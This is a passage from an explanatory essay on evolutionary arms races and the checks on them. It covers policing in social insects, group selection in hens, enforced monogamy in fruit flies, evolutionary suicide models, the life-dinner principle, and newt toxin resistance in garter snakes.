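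This can work without organisms recognising their relatives, because neighbours tend to be relatives if offspring stay close to their parents. Kerr and colleagues tested the effect of local movement in 2006 with a virus that infects *Escherichia coli*. They kept bacteria and viruses in many small wells and transferred samples between the wells. "Rapacious" virus strains displaced more "prudent" strains that shared their bacteria, although the prudent strains were more productive alone. Rapacious strains evolved when viruses could move between any two wells, but prudent strains dominated when viruses could move only between nearby wells.

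The wells differed only in how the viruses moved, so the experiment is strong evidence that local interaction can restrain competition. Local interaction has this effect only if the offspring of restrained groups can spread to other places, which is why kinship does so little to restrain male fig wasps.

### Policing

Policing is behaviour that suppresses competition among other members of a group. Frank (2003), in *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation*, models policing that reduces the damage to the group but also uses up some of the police's own vigour. If full-time policing takes a fraction c of an individual's vigour, policing can spread when

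r < 1 − c

so it spreads more easily where relatedness is low. Groups of strangers waste more, which leaves more for policing to save.

Suppose c is 0.2 and one of ten strangers polices at a tenth of full effort. It loses 2% of its vigour, but the group's output rises from 10% to 10.9% of its potential, so the policing individual's fitness rises by almost 7%. In a group with a relatedness of 0.9, the same effort raises output only from 90% to 90.9%, a gain of 1% that does not make up for the 2% loss.

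Honeybees are the classic example of policing. Workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, but other workers usually eat them. On the scale that Frank uses for this case, a worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.5. Her relatedness to another worker's sons is 0.25 + 0.5/n, where n is the number of males the queen has mated with. With one mate this is 0.75, so a worker does better to leave the eggs alone. With ten mates it is 0.3, so a worker does better to eat them and make room for the queen's sons. Honeybee queens mate with many males. Brandvain and Wade note that among wasps, too, policing is most common where relatedness is lowest.

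Policing takes little effort when it only means eating an egg. Rankin and colleagues point out that when policing takes more effort, it creates another commons problem, because an individual can save resources by leaving it to others. Frank finds that strong or well-fed individuals should do most of the policing, since it takes a smaller share of their resources.

Policing can also hide competitiveness without removing it. In Frank's model, strongly policed individuals may evolve to be more competitive than before, because their competitiveness does little damage while the policing lasts. Frank, quoted by Brandvain and Wade, compares this to the high internal pressure of a deep-sea fish, which explodes when brought to the surface. If policing broke down, such a group could waste more than one that had never been policed.

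### Falling numbers

As competition shrinks a population, each individual meets fewer rivals, so weapons may bring less benefit. Rankin and colleagues suggest that this feedback can prevent the population from collapsing. Their possible example is bacteria that make less of the toxins they use against competitors when the population is sparse. But these cells are adjusting their behaviour, so the example does not show that falling numbers have reversed an arms race.

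Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004), in *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, describe a model by Dercole and colleagues of an evolutionary race in which larger bodies help animals compete but reduce their reproduction. The competitive advantage of a larger body is proportional to population density, while the loss of reproduction is the same at any density. If the population halves, so does the advantage, and selection may begin to favour smaller bodies.

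But this feedback may come too late. In the same model, the population can evolve larger and larger bodies until its density suddenly drops from high to low. Selection then favors smaller bodies, but a harsh winter or a run of bad luck may wipe out the sparse population before it recovers.

### Selecting whole cages of hens

A group that wastes its resources may also die out or leave fewer descendants than other groups. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) write in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* that this kind of selection is most effective when groups are small, consist of relatives, rarely exchange members, and leave no survivors when they fail. Muir and colleagues add that most biologists think these conditions are too rare in nature for selection between whole groups to explain much cooperation, although the debate continues.

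A breeder can create such conditions deliberately. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment that began with a line of White Leghorn hens in 1982. Hens that share a cage may injure or kill one another by pecking, so farmers often trim their beaks. Muir housed the daughters of each cockerel together, in cages of nine according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, and selected or rejected each family as a group.

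Yearly mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, with most of the improvement in survival coming by the third. Hens survived an average of 348 days of the year, up from 169, and laid 237 eggs each, up from 91. Longer survival alone would account for about 90 of the 146 extra eggs, and the rest came from hens laying more often.

Unselected hens that lived one to a cage had a mortality of 9.1%. The selected hens survived as well with cage-mates as ordinary hens did alone, suggesting that selection had removed nearly all the deaths caused by living together. But the experiment kept unselected hens only in single cages, so better care over the years may explain some of the fall in mortality. In a companion paper, Craig and Muir (1996) kept both lines in shared cages of twelve to compare their behaviour. The mortality experiment also measured only the harm that hens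 did to one another, not the resources they put into doing it.

Some popular accounts, including ProSocial World's *Truth and reconciliation for group selection*, describe a second set of hens that Muir bred from the best layer in each cage, but the comparison in his own paper is with unselected hens. An experiment with quail comes close to that missing comparison. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* reports that breeders selected one line, under restricted feeding, only for the effect of a bird's genes on its own weight. The birds grew no heavier, and more of them died. A second line, also selected for its effect on cage-mates, gained about half a gram per hatch.

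Living with relatives also seems to matter. When Muir and colleagues selected quail on both individual and group performance, weight increased ten times as fast in cages of relatives as in cages of randomly chosen birds. Mortality was 6.6% among the relatives and 8.5% among the others. The hens lived in family groups too, so both kinship and selection between groups probably contributed to their improvement.

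### Enforced monogamy in fruit flies

Holland and Rice (1999) removed competition for mates among male fruit flies instead of selecting against it. Males normally compete to mate with several females, and females mate with several males. They gave each female in their experimental populations a single male, chosen at random. Males in the control populations still had to compete.

A monogamous male loses by harming his mate because all his offspring are hers, but a male who competes for mates may gain from it. *Precopulatory but not postcopulatory male reproductive traits diverge* explains that proteins in a male's seminal fluid benefit him but harm the female. After 47 generations, monogamous male flies had become less harmful, and females from the competing populations were better at resisting harm. The monogamous populations also had a net reproductive rate about 30% higher, which means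 competition had been reducing the flies' reproduction.

Critics have suggested instead that the set-up might have favoured smaller males, which could be less harmful because of their size, or that inbreeding might have changed the flies. Rice and Holland (2005), in *Experimentally enforced monogamy*, considered these objections reasonable in principle but concluded from a quantitative analysis that the evidence did not support them. *Evolution of mate-harm, longevity and behaviour in male fruit flies* reports another experiment, in which males became worse at sperm competition in populations kept with more females than males. This fits the idea that selection maintains these abilities only while rivals are common.

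Much of the 30% loss comes from harm to females, so the figure does not measure how much of their resources males spend on rivalry. Sexual competition also doesn't always reduce a population's output. *Courtship Song Does Not Increase the Rate of Adaptation* describes dung beetles that researchers exposed to radiation, which causes mutations. After two generations, females from lines with competition for mates were more productive than females from lines without it, presumably because competition had removed some of the harmful mutations. Results from other species are mixed. The fruit flies may have benefited from monogamy partly because they were already well adapted to the laboratory.

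### Short-stemmed cereals

People can also select a field of wheat as a group. The Australian agronomist Colin Donald argued in *The breeding of crop ideotypes* (1968) that the ideal crop plant would be a weak competitor, because in a field of identical plants none gains by shading the others. His ideal wheat plant had one short, strong stem, a few small upright leaves and a large ear.

In the same year, Jennings and de Jesus reported that selection within a field can lower yield. Short rice varieties produced more grain than tall ones when each grew in its own plot, but the tall ones displaced them in mixed plots.

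Later yield trials support Donald's argument. Austin and colleagues (1980) grew old and new English winter wheats side by side, controlling disease and keeping the tall varieties from falling over. The newest varieties yielded about 40% more grain than the oldest, although their total mass above ground was similar. The newer wheats were shorter and put about half of that mass into grain, compared with about 35% in the oldest.

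This case comes closest of the three to showing resources move from rivalry into reproduction. But not all of the extra stem in the old varieties was wasted, because a plant needs some height to spread out its leaves. Breeders also changed many other traits. Short wheat stays upright when farmers use a lot of fertiliser, which would help even a plant without neighbours. And short crops depend on farmers to keep out weeds and taller varieties, which would otherwise invade the field easily.

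### How a population can evolve to extinction

Evolutionary suicide happens when selection within a population favours traits that drive it extinct. Matsuda and Abrams published an early model of it in *Timid consumers* (1994), which Vitale and Kisdi reanalysed in *Evolutionary suicide of prey* (2018). In the model, prey that put more effort into finding food have more young but also meet more predators. The number of predators is fixed because they live mainly on something else. A predator is no danger to other prey while it is eating what it has caught.

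In one of the examples in both papers, the prey population grows at the rate

growth per individual = c/(1 + c) − 0.1 − 0.25n − 0.45c/(1 + cn)

where c is foraging effort and n is the density of prey. The first term is births, the next two are deaths from other causes and from crowding, and the last is deaths from predators. The fraction of predators that are hunting instead of eating is 1/(1 + cn). It rises when prey are scarce or hide more.

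The density at which births balance deaths depends on how much effort the prey put into foraging:

| Foraging effort | Stable density | Density below which the prey die out | Predators hunting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.55 | 11% |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.54 | 16% |
| 2 | 1.22 | 0.55 | 29% |
| 1.6 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 44% |
| 1.5 | none | any density | – |

Suppose all the prey have a foraging effort of 2, and a mutant appears with an effort of 1.9. Its birth rate is 0.0115 lower, but its death rate from predators is 0.0131 lower, so it spreads. Once it is common, prey are fewer and harder to catch, so more of the predators are hunting at any time. This makes caution even more valuable, and a still more cautious mutant spreads.

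At an effort of 1.6, the population is close to collapse, but selection still favours caution. A mutant with an effort of 1.5 has a birth rate 0.015 lower and a death rate 0.020 lower. It can survive while rare because the bolder prey around it occupy more than half the predators. That protection disappears as the mutants replace the bolder prey, and a population made up only of mutants shrinks at any density until it dies out.

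Selection does not prevent this because it depends on how the mutant fares relative to other prey, and the same predators hunt them all. A mutant that leaves more predators free to hunt harms its competitors as much as itself, so the harm does not affect which type has more descendants. The same thing happens in Frank's model when one group makes up the whole population.

### Why a sudden threshold matters

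The prey in this example reach the point of no return at an effort of about 1.58. Their density at that point is still about 0.71, more than a third of what it was at an effort of 4, but it then falls to zero.

If the density had instead declined smoothly to zero as the trait evolved, selection would have stopped the decline. Individuals in a nearly empty habitat have almost no effect on one another, so a mutant's success depends on how well it can survive and reproduce without neighbours. The mutants that do this best can also maintain the largest populations, so selection moves the population away from extinction. Dieckmann and Ferrière show this mathematically for a simple case. When the population collapses at a sudden threshold, it is still dense enough just before the collapse for a trait to benefit its bearers at the expense of others.

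Vitale and Kisdi also show that the result depends on what the predators eat. If they eat only the evolving prey, they become rarer along with it, and evolutionary suicide cannot happen. It also cannot happen in the version where predators hunt two kinds of prey in the same place, because they spend their time on the more common kind. When the predators depend partly on the evolving prey and hunt another kind elsewhere, extinction remains possible over a wide range of conditions in one example but only a narrow range in another. Vitale and Kisdi also found that evolution can endanger a population indirectly, by allowing another prey species to move in, which then supports enough predators to make evolutionary suicide possible.

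They proved that extinction in the original model can result only from prey becoming more cautious, never from prey foraging more. The model therefore shows how selection can destroy a population, but not how rivalry can. Matsuda and Abrams modelled rivalry in another paper the same year. In that model, larger animals compete better but need more resources. Bodies keep getting larger and the population keeps shrinking, but its density never reaches zero, so only chance events can drive it extinct.

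Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001) modelled this kind of race with the added assumption that animals in sparse populations reproduce less, for instance because they have trouble finding mates. This creates a threshold below which the population cannot recover. If large bodies give a strong enough advantage, selection pushes the population below the threshold and it dies out.

Overharvesting can have the same effect. *Self-extinction through optimizing selection* (Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2013) describes a model in which an animal that harvests its food more intensively always does better than its competitors. The food supply cannot recover once it becomes too sparse. Harvesting gradually intensifies until the food suddenly runs out and the consumers die too. In one version, the populations begin to fluctuate strongly before the collapse, so unstable numbers could be a warning sign.

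### Bacteria that destroyed their own populations

The clearest experimental evidence comes from *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium. When food runs out, its cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body, where some turn into spores that can survive starvation and many others die. Certain mutant strains, called cheaters, make few or no spores alone but more than their share in a mixed group.

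Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, mixed different cheaters with normal bacteria and put the mixtures through repeated cycles of starvation and growth. Some cheaters became common without much effect on the population. Others either caused a crash that the population survived or died out while the normal bacteria recovered. In some mixtures, the cheaters became so common that too few cells could make spores, and the whole population died.

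These experiments show that a trait can spread within a population and then destroy it. They do not show how often this happens in nature, where bacteria from elsewhere can recolonise an empty patch. The cheaters spread by exploiting cooperation rather than by putting ever more resources into weapons, so the experiments are evidence that evolution can make a population collapse, but not that a runaway arms race can.

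A chance mutation can also save a population. In 2006, Fiegna and colleagues reported that one cheater had gained a single mutation that let it make spores without help. The new strain outcompeted both its cheating ancestor and the original cooperative bacteria. If the mutation had come a few cycles later, the population might already have died out.

### Fossil ostracods and male investment

Martins and colleagues (2018) looked for evidence over longer periods in ostracods, tiny crustaceans whose two-part shells fossilise well. In the group they studied, males have longer shells than females because the shells have to make room for their large sexual organs. The difference between male and female shells therefore gives a rough measure of how much males invested in reproduction, even in species that died out tens of millions of years ago.

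*High male sexual investment as a driver of extinction in fossil ostracods* compared 93 species that lived late in the age of the dinosaurs. Species with the highest male investment had an estimated extinction rate ten times that of species with the lowest.

This evidence is unusually direct because it concerns actual extinctions rather than signs of risk in living species. But it is still a correlation, and something else about the species with large males might have made them vulnerable. It also does not show that male investment alone caused extinctions. If males had less to spare for survival, or females had less food, a species might have coped in normal times but not when conditions changed. The evidence fits a gradual weakening better than the sudden collapse in Gyllenberg and Parvinen's model, though it cannot rule out either.

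### The populations that nobody sees

Populations that have destroyed themselves are no longer there to study, so the surviving ones make rivalry seem to stop in time more often than it does.

A simple calculation shows how large this bias could be. Suppose 500 populations have effective brakes and a 1% chance of collapsing each century, while another 500 have weak brakes and a 10% chance. After 50 centuries, about 303 of the first group and 3 of the second remain. A biologist who arrived then would find effective brakes in 99% of the surviving populations and might conclude that selection nearly always produces them, even though half of the original populations lacked them.

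The same process may explain why some brakes on rivalry look well designed. In certain social amoebae, which also form spores on a stalk, Rankin and colleagues note that some mutations that would let cells cheat also prevent them from making spores, so those cheaters cannot take over. Populations without this brake may have existed and died out.

A species with intense internal conflict may die out sooner, or lose its place to a competitor that wastes less. Rankin and colleagues call this selection at the level of the species. But it can only remove species after they have become wasteful. It doesn't stop selection from favouring rivalry within the surviving species, and new wasteful species can keep evolving to replace the extinct ones.

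Biologists therefore don't know how common evolutionary suicide is. Researchers can watch laboratory populations collapse and repeat the experiment, but they also choose which strains to test. Fossils are useful because they include species that failed, but a species that died out quickly had less time to leave any, so the most severe cases are the most likely to be missing.

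## Whether prey outrun predators because more is at stake for them

Most of the races so far have been between rivals that compete for the same thing. Predators and prey want opposite things, and they have different amounts to lose. A rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses one only misses a meal. This difference is the basis of the life–dinner principle. In the original passage, quoted in Wiktionary's *life-dinner principle*, Dawkins and Krebs reasoned that mutations that make foxes lose races might survive longer among foxes than mutations that make rabbits lose races can among rabbits.

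The argument is that losing an encounter is worse for the prey than for the predator, so selection for escaping is stronger than selection for catching. On this account, prey evolve faster and stay ahead, so most attacks fail.

In many predator species, most attacks fail. *Predation Under Heat Stress*, a 2026 paper on mites, lists success rates of 29% for lions, 28% for leopards, 5% for grey reef sharks and 2.5% for assassin bugs, and treats most such figures as confirming the principle. It also lists exceptions, including a spider that catches 85% of the ants it attacks. But a low success rate need not mean that a predator is losing the arms race. Humphreys and Ruxton, in *The Dicey Dinner Dilemma* (2020), mention pitcher plants that capture only 1–2% of the insects that visit them. A plant that waits with an open trap loses very little when an insect leaves, so catching 1% may be enough.

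McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024) showed in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* that selection isn't necessarily stronger on prey just because death is worse than a missed meal. Dawkins had given the main reason in 1982 with his rare-enemy principle, which holds that abundant prey evolve little in response to predators they seldom meet. If there are ten prey animals for every predator, the average predator takes part in ten times as many encounters as the average prey animal, which can offset the lower stakes of each encounter for the predator. Other biologists had noticed that the higher stakes for prey and the rarity of predators have opposite effects, but McLean and colleagues found no earlier model that weighed one against the other.

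### Weighing one life against many dinners

McLean and colleagues' first model measures fitness by lifespan. Each population stays the same size, and whenever an animal dies, the offspring of a living member of its species replaces it. An animal that lives twice as long as another therefore leaves twice as many descendants on average.

The model needs six quantities, shown here in slightly simplified notation:

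| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| a | attacks per predator per unit of time | 1 |
| p | chance that an attack ends in a kill | 0.5 |
| k | number of predators per prey animal | 0.1 |
| m | baseline mortality of prey: their death rate from everything except this predator | 1 |
| M | baseline mortality of predators: their death rate from everything except hunger | 1 |
| b | sensitivity to starvation: how strongly poor hunting raises the predators' death rate | 0.1 |

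Each predator makes ap kills per unit of time. Spread across the prey population, these kills add apk to each prey animal's death rate. When the death rate doesn't change with age, average lifespan is one divided by that rate, so

prey lifespan = 1 / (m + apk)

A single failure does not kill a predator, but a predator that makes few kills tends to die sooner. McLean and colleagues assume that its death rate from hunger is b divided by the number of kills it makes per unit of time:

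predator lifespan = 1 / (M + b/(ap))

Halving the number of kills doubles the death rate from hunger, so one more failure matters much more to a predator that rarely succeeds than to one that usually does. A low b describes an animal that can survive a long run of failures, such as a snake that can go months between meals.

The strength of selection is the proportion by which an animal's lifespan grows, compared with the average for its species, for each small change in p in its favour. Prey benefit when p falls and predators when it rises. The two strengths are

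selection on prey = ak / (m + apk)

selection on predators = b / (bp + Map²)

Setting the first above the second and simplifying gives the condition for stronger selection on prey:

b < (ap)² × k × M/m

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.5² × 0.1 × 1, or 0.025. The predators' b is 0.1, four times this threshold, so selection is stronger on the predators (about 0.33) than on the prey (about 0.095).

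With these figures, a prey animal that escapes 60% of attacks instead of 50% lowers its death rate from 1.05 to 1.04 and lives about 1% longer. A predator that succeeds in 60% of attacks instead of 50% lowers its death rate from 1.2 to 1.167 and lives almost 3% longer. The predator's lifespan increases more even though, as the life–dinner principle assumes, every successful attack kills the prey and the predator survives every failed one.

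### Why the share of deaths matters

Both formulas for selection have the same form once deaths from the contest are separated from other deaths:

strength of selection = (share of deaths that come from the contest) / p

For prey, these are deaths from this predator, and for predators, deaths from hunger. In the example, the predator accounts for 0.05 of the prey's total death rate of 1.05, or 4.8%, and hunger accounts for 0.2 of the predators' total of 1.2, or 16.7%. Dividing each share by 0.5 gives 0.095 and 0.33 again. Selection is stronger on the species in which these deaths are a larger share of the total.

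This explains an odd result that McLean and colleagues report. If prey die only from this predator and predators die only from hunger, selection is equally strong on both, at 1/p, however well the predators tolerate hunger. Predators that tolerate hunger better live longer, but hunger still causes all their deaths, just as predation causes all prey deaths.

The share of deaths also matters because the example's numbers are unrealistic. With one attack per unit of time and a lifespan of less than one unit, the average predator would attack less than once in its life. McLean and colleagues used the same attack rate in their chart of this model, so the prey numbers at which the chart shows selection shifting from one species to the other are not forecasts for real animals.

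Suppose instead that a predator attacks 200 times a year and makes 100 kills, and that there are 1,000 prey animals for each predator. Predation then adds 0.1 a year to the prey's death rate. If other causes add 0.9, predation causes one prey death in ten. If hunger causes one predator death in five, selection is twice as strong on the predators as on the prey. With only 100 prey per predator and everything else the same, predation would cause 53% of prey deaths, and selection would be more than twice as strong on the prey as on the predators. Predators can therefore be a common cause of prey deaths even when prey outnumber them a hundred to one, if each predator kills often enough.

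Carlsson and colleagues had made a similar argument in words in 2009. As Humphreys and Ruxton summarise it, the principle should hold where a predator is the main cause of death for a prey species that makes up little of the predator's diet. Selection should be stronger on the predator where it depends on one kind of prey but kills few of them.

The ecologist Andrew Sih pointed out that escaping is of little use to a prey animal about to starve, while a starving predator may need its next meal to survive. Peter Abrams had already objected in 1986 that predators that fail often enough die as surely as prey that fail once.

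### What happens when speed evolves

Stronger selection on prey would not by itself show that they stay ahead, so McLean and colleagues' second model lets the average running speed of each species evolve. Individual speeds vary by the same amount within each species, and the faster animal wins any encounter. If the two averages are equal, half of all attacks succeed, so prey are ahead when fewer than half do.

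How much extra speed helps depends on the gap between the species. Let d be the difference between their average speeds, in units of the standard deviation of speed within each species. A small increase in one species' average speed changes p, for each unit of increase, by

e^(−d²/4) / (2√π)

If the two species are equally fast, making the prey a tenth of a unit faster lowers p by 2.8 percentage points. The same improvement lowers p by about 1 point if the predators are two units faster, and by only 0.05 points if they are four units faster. When predators are that far ahead, slightly faster prey still lose nearly every chase, and how long they live depends mostly on whether they happen to meet a predator. Slightly faster predators also gain almost nothing, because they were already winning. Selection on speed therefore weakens in both species.

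Since it weakens equally in both, this effect slows the race without stopping the leader from pulling further ahead. The gap can stop growing because each extra kill matters less to predators as they become more successful. With the values in the table of symbols, the strength of selection on p changes as follows:

| Attacks that succeed | Selection on prey | Selection on predators |
|---|---|---|
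| 10% | 0.099 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 0.095 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.092 | 0.11 |

Selection on predators is about 45 times as strong when they catch 10% of the animals they attack as when they catch 90%, while selection on prey barely changes. If predators fall behind, they come under strong selection to catch up, but prey that fall behind may not. A predator's low success rate is therefore poor evidence that selection on it is weak.

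In McLean and colleagues' calculations, capture success often settles at an intermediate value, where both species get faster at the same pace. Putting the selection strengths from the first model into the second gives a rough estimate of this value. The estimates here use a b of 0.025 and take all other values except the number of prey from the table of symbols. With one prey animal per predator, about 16% of attacks would succeed once the gap stopped changing. With ten, half would succeed, and with 40 or more, nearly all would. McLean and colleagues likewise found that success could easily approach 100% where prey were abundant, but never fell close to zero under the conditions they examined.

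Predators in these models attack whichever prey they meet. Real predators may pick out the young, the old or the sick. Selection on prey might then favour resistance to disease more than speed. Killing an old animal that would not have bred again has little effect on selection. *Coevolutionary patterns caused by prey selection* (2018) describes a model in which predators choose the prey whose traits best match their own. In this model, the two species could settle into a stable but lopsided pattern, even though the selection pressures on them had the same shape.

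### Whether the faster-evolving side wins

Even if selection is stronger on prey, it gives them an advantage only if it makes them evolve faster and evolving faster helps them, and neither is certain. Strong selection can use up the heritable variation in a trait, which slows its later evolution. Generation times also differ, and McLean and colleagues found that the species with the shorter generations did not always end up ahead.

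Slow evolution can even be an advantage. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, studied mutualisms, in which two species both benefit but may have conflicting interests in how the gains are divided. They found that the slower-evolving species could end up with the larger share. Slow evolution works like a commitment in bargaining, because a species that cannot change quickly leaves its partner to adjust. The name plays on the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay where she is.

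In *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) examined whether this can also happen between enemies. In their model of conflict, each species has two strategies. For example, prey might hide in grass or in trees, and predators might search one or the other. Predators do well when they search where the prey are hiding, and prey do well otherwise. Whichever species is losing is under selection to switch.

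If prey took 50 years to evolve a new hiding place after predators found the old one, and predators then took 100 years to find the new one, the prey would be ahead for 100 of every 150 years. If the two response times were reversed, the predators would be ahead for two thirds of the time.

Veller and colleagues found that evolving faster was an advantage in this game in the long run, whether through shorter generations, more mutations, stronger selection or a larger population. The Red King effect appeared only in some mutualisms. In their mutualism game, each partner prefers a different arrangement, but both do better under either arrangement than when their strategies don't match.

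When the payoffs from a mismatch were low, the species under weaker selection did better in the long run. A species can leave an arrangement only by first becoming worse off, which selection opposes. When selection on a species is weak, chance can more easily move it out of the arrangement its partner prefers, and the partner then adapts. Differences in generation time and mutation rate had no effect on which species did better in the long run.

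A predator and its prey have no such arrangement to protect, so the Red King effect gives little reason to expect slowly evolving predators to win. Veller and colleagues' result supports the last step of the life–dinner argument, that the species under stronger selection gains an advantage in the race. But their model takes the strength of selection on each species as given, and in McLean and colleagues' model, higher stakes in a single encounter do not necessarily make selection stronger.

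Prey abundance also has opposite effects in the two models. In McLean and colleagues' model, each individual is attacked less often when prey are abundant, so selection on prey is weaker. In Veller and colleagues' model, a larger population evolves more effectively because useful mutations arise more often and chance interferes less with selection. McLean and colleagues' model omits this second effect, so it may overestimate how far abundant prey should fall behind.

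### Predators that call off the chase

Humphreys and Ruxton offer another explanation for why so many attacks fail, which doesn't require predators to lag behind in evolution. A fleeing animal may do something dangerous, such as running over loose rocks, turning sharply at high speed or entering a strong current. The predator must then take the same kind of risk or lose its prey. The risk is worth taking for the prey if it lowers its total chance of death, while the predator has to weigh one meal against the danger of injury.

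Their model begins with a choice between a safe path and a risky one. If the prey takes the safe path, the predator follows and catches it with probability Cₛ. The risky path itself kills the prey with probability Cₐ, and a predator that follows has a separate chance Cₚ of catching it. The predator gets to eat the prey in either case. If the meal is worth B to the predator and following reduces its fitness by an average of Q through injury, it should follow only if

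B × (Cₐ + Cₚ − CₐCₚ) > Q

If the predator will not follow, the prey should take the risky path whenever Cₐ is less than Cₛ.

Suppose the prey has a 40% chance of dying on the safe path. On the risky path, it has a 5% chance of a fatal fall and, if the predator follows, a 30% chance of capture. A predator that followed would get a meal 33.5% of the time, counting prey that fell. If the average harm from following equals half a meal, the predator does better to stop. The risky path is then the better choice for the prey too, because its chance of dying falls from 40% to 5%.

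The contrast between losing a life and losing a dinner explains behavior during a chase better than it explains evolutionary rates, because each animal is deciding what to do in that one chase. McLean and colleagues add that the rarity of predators should strengthen the effect. Each predator takes part in more encounters than each prey animal, so it would face the same risk more often and should accept less of it each time.

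Humphreys and Ruxton did not test the model with data. It predicts that predators will abandon more chases where the ground is unsafe, which researchers could check in the field or in an experiment. However, it is difficult to tell whether a predator was unwilling or unable to continue.

### What remains of the life–dinner principle

The principle still holds when everything else is equal. If the predators in the first example had a b of 0.01 instead of 0.1, perhaps because they could live on other food for a while, selection on them would fall from 0.33 to 0.039, less than half the strength of selection on the prey. McLean and colleagues conclude that other differences between predators and prey easily override this effect. They also cite food-web studies in which traits for finding and catching food generally evolved faster than traits that protect against being eaten.

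Neither principle predicts what share of its resources an animal will devote to the race. Speed has no drawback in McLean and colleagues' model, so both species get faster forever. In real animals, speed takes resources away from reproduction, so a gazelle that puts slightly less into speed may be more likely to die young but still leave more descendants. Dawkins expects the best leg length for a gazelle to be shorter where there are fewer predators.

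Adding this trade-off to the earlier example sets an upper limit on how much reproduction prey should give up for defence. Each predator attacks 200 times a year, and prey die from other causes at a rate of 0.9 a year. With 1,000 prey animals per predator, the total death rate would be 1.1 for a prey animal that never escaped and 0.9 for one that always did. Perfect defence would therefore be worth giving up at most 18% of yearly reproduction. With 100 prey animals per predator, the death rates would be 2.9 and 0.9, and the limit would be 69%.

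These are limits, not predictions, because an imperfect defence that uses fewer resources will often be better. The limit approaches 100% only if the predator would cause almost every death among undefended prey. Even if an animal's life is at stake in every chase, its best strategy may be to devote few resources to running.

Dawkins originally based the rare-enemy principle on drawbacks like these. Britton (2009), in *Evolution in a host-parasite system*, explains the argument and models it with cuckoos and their hosts. A defence with no drawbacks is worth having even against a rare enemy. But a bird that throws out suspicious eggs will sometimes throw out its own, whether or not cuckoos are nearby. Where cuckoos are rare, these errors outweigh the benefit, and selection favours birds that accept every egg.

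One defence can also make an enemy too rare for another defence to be worthwhile. In Britton's model, reed warblers reject cuckoo eggs but not cuckoo chicks because rejecting eggs leaves too few cuckoo chicks in their nests to justify a second defence. Superb fairy-wrens in Australia accept the eggs of a different cuckoo species but sometimes desert its chicks. Britton attributes the difference largely to Australia's longer breeding season and the fairy-wrens' faster hatching, which give a pair that deserts its nest a better chance of raising another brood that year.

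## What measured predator–prey races look like

In these models, whether predators or prey get ahead depends on quantities that are hard to measure in the wild, such as how many predators die of hunger. Field biologists usually start with the simpler question of whether a predator and its prey are in an arms race at all.

Good evidence for a race would show that each species exerts selection on the other, so that differences among predators affect which prey survive and differences among prey affect which predators do well. It would also show that the best-defended prey live alongside the best-equipped predators, and that both species' traits increase over time. Researchers can stop a virus or its host from evolving and see what changes, but they can't do this with animals such as lions, so in studies of predators and prey they usually have part of the evidence and infer the rest.

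The pronghorn, a North American antelope, can run at 100 kilometres an hour, far faster than any predator it faces today. Textbooks have explained its speed as a response to *Miracinonyx*, an extinct cat built like a cheetah. But *Elbow-joint morphology in the North American 'cheetah-like' cat Miracinonyx trumani* notes recent studies suggesting that the cat hunted many kinds of prey and could still grapple with its forelegs, an ability that specialised runners tend to lose. Pronghorns may still have evolved to run faster because of the cat, but their speed alone doesn't show that they did.

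### Poisonous newts and resistant snakes

The newts of western North America provide much better evidence. Their skin contains tetrodotoxin, the poison also found in pufferfish. Nerves and muscles work by letting sodium ions through channels in their cell membranes, and the toxin plugs these channels. Some newts carry 14 milligrams, enough to kill 10 to 20 people. In many places, common garter snakes can eat the newts because the sodium channels in the snakes' muscles have changed shape and the toxin no longer binds to them well.

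Researchers measure a snake's resistance to newt toxin by timing it along a track before and after injecting it with the toxin, and finding the dose that halves its speed. In *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008) compared snake resistance with newt toxicity at 28 places between British Columbia and southern California. They multiplied the injected doses by 40 because a snake must swallow 40 times the injected dose to be slowed by the same amount.

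Snakes and newts were counted as matched if eating a local newt could slow a local snake to between 15% and 85% of its normal speed. Below 15%, the snake is paralysed or dies and the newt escapes. Above 85%, the snake is unaffected and the newt dies. If every meal falls outside this range on the same side, a slightly more toxic newt or a slightly more resistant snake does no better than its neighbours, so neither species exerts selection on the other.

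Average toxicity ranged from undetectable to 4.69 milligrams per newt, and more toxic newts generally lived alongside more resistant snakes (a rank correlation of 0.71). The test for a match gave a less tidy picture:

| Situation | Number of places |
|---|---|
| Newts and snakes matched | 14 |
| Only the most toxic newts could slow a snake, and only slightly | 4 |
| Newts almost free of toxin, snakes with little resistance | 6 |
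| Moderately to highly toxic newts, snakes unaffected by them | 4 |

The last two rows show the ten mismatches. In all of them, the snakes' resistance exceeded the newts' toxicity, and no site had newts too toxic for every local snake to eat.

Only the last four places look like an escape from an arms race. In the six places above them, the snakes are about as resistant as garter snakes that have never lived with toxic newts, and they are ahead only because the local newts have so little toxin. These populations may never have entered a race, or toxin and resistance may both have declined after one. The four escapes are in just two regions, the San Francisco Bay Area and the central Sierra Nevada, and Hanifin and colleagues think they represent only one or two separate evolutionary events.

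The snakes could get so far ahead because a few changes to one protein can greatly increase resistance. The newts in the four places had probably not reached a physical limit on toxicity, since newts in Oregon are more toxic. However, some samples were small, with as few as two newts from one place, and may have missed the most toxic animals.

### What resistance costs a snake

If resistance had no drawbacks, selection would not favor losing it in snakes that had escaped the arms race. Hague, Toledo and colleagues (2018), in *Large‐effect mutations generate trade‐off between predatory and locomotor ability*, looked for a drawback in 172 newborn snakes from California and the Pacific Northwest, two regions where resistance evolved separately. In California, snakes with the most resistant type of channel, which has four changes, crawled more slowly than snakes with the original type. In the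 Pacific Northwest, where resistance is less extreme, the type of channel had no detectable effect on crawling speed.

The team also produced the channels in frog eggs. The Californian channel withstood 260 times as much toxin as the original, but needed a stronger electrical signal to open.

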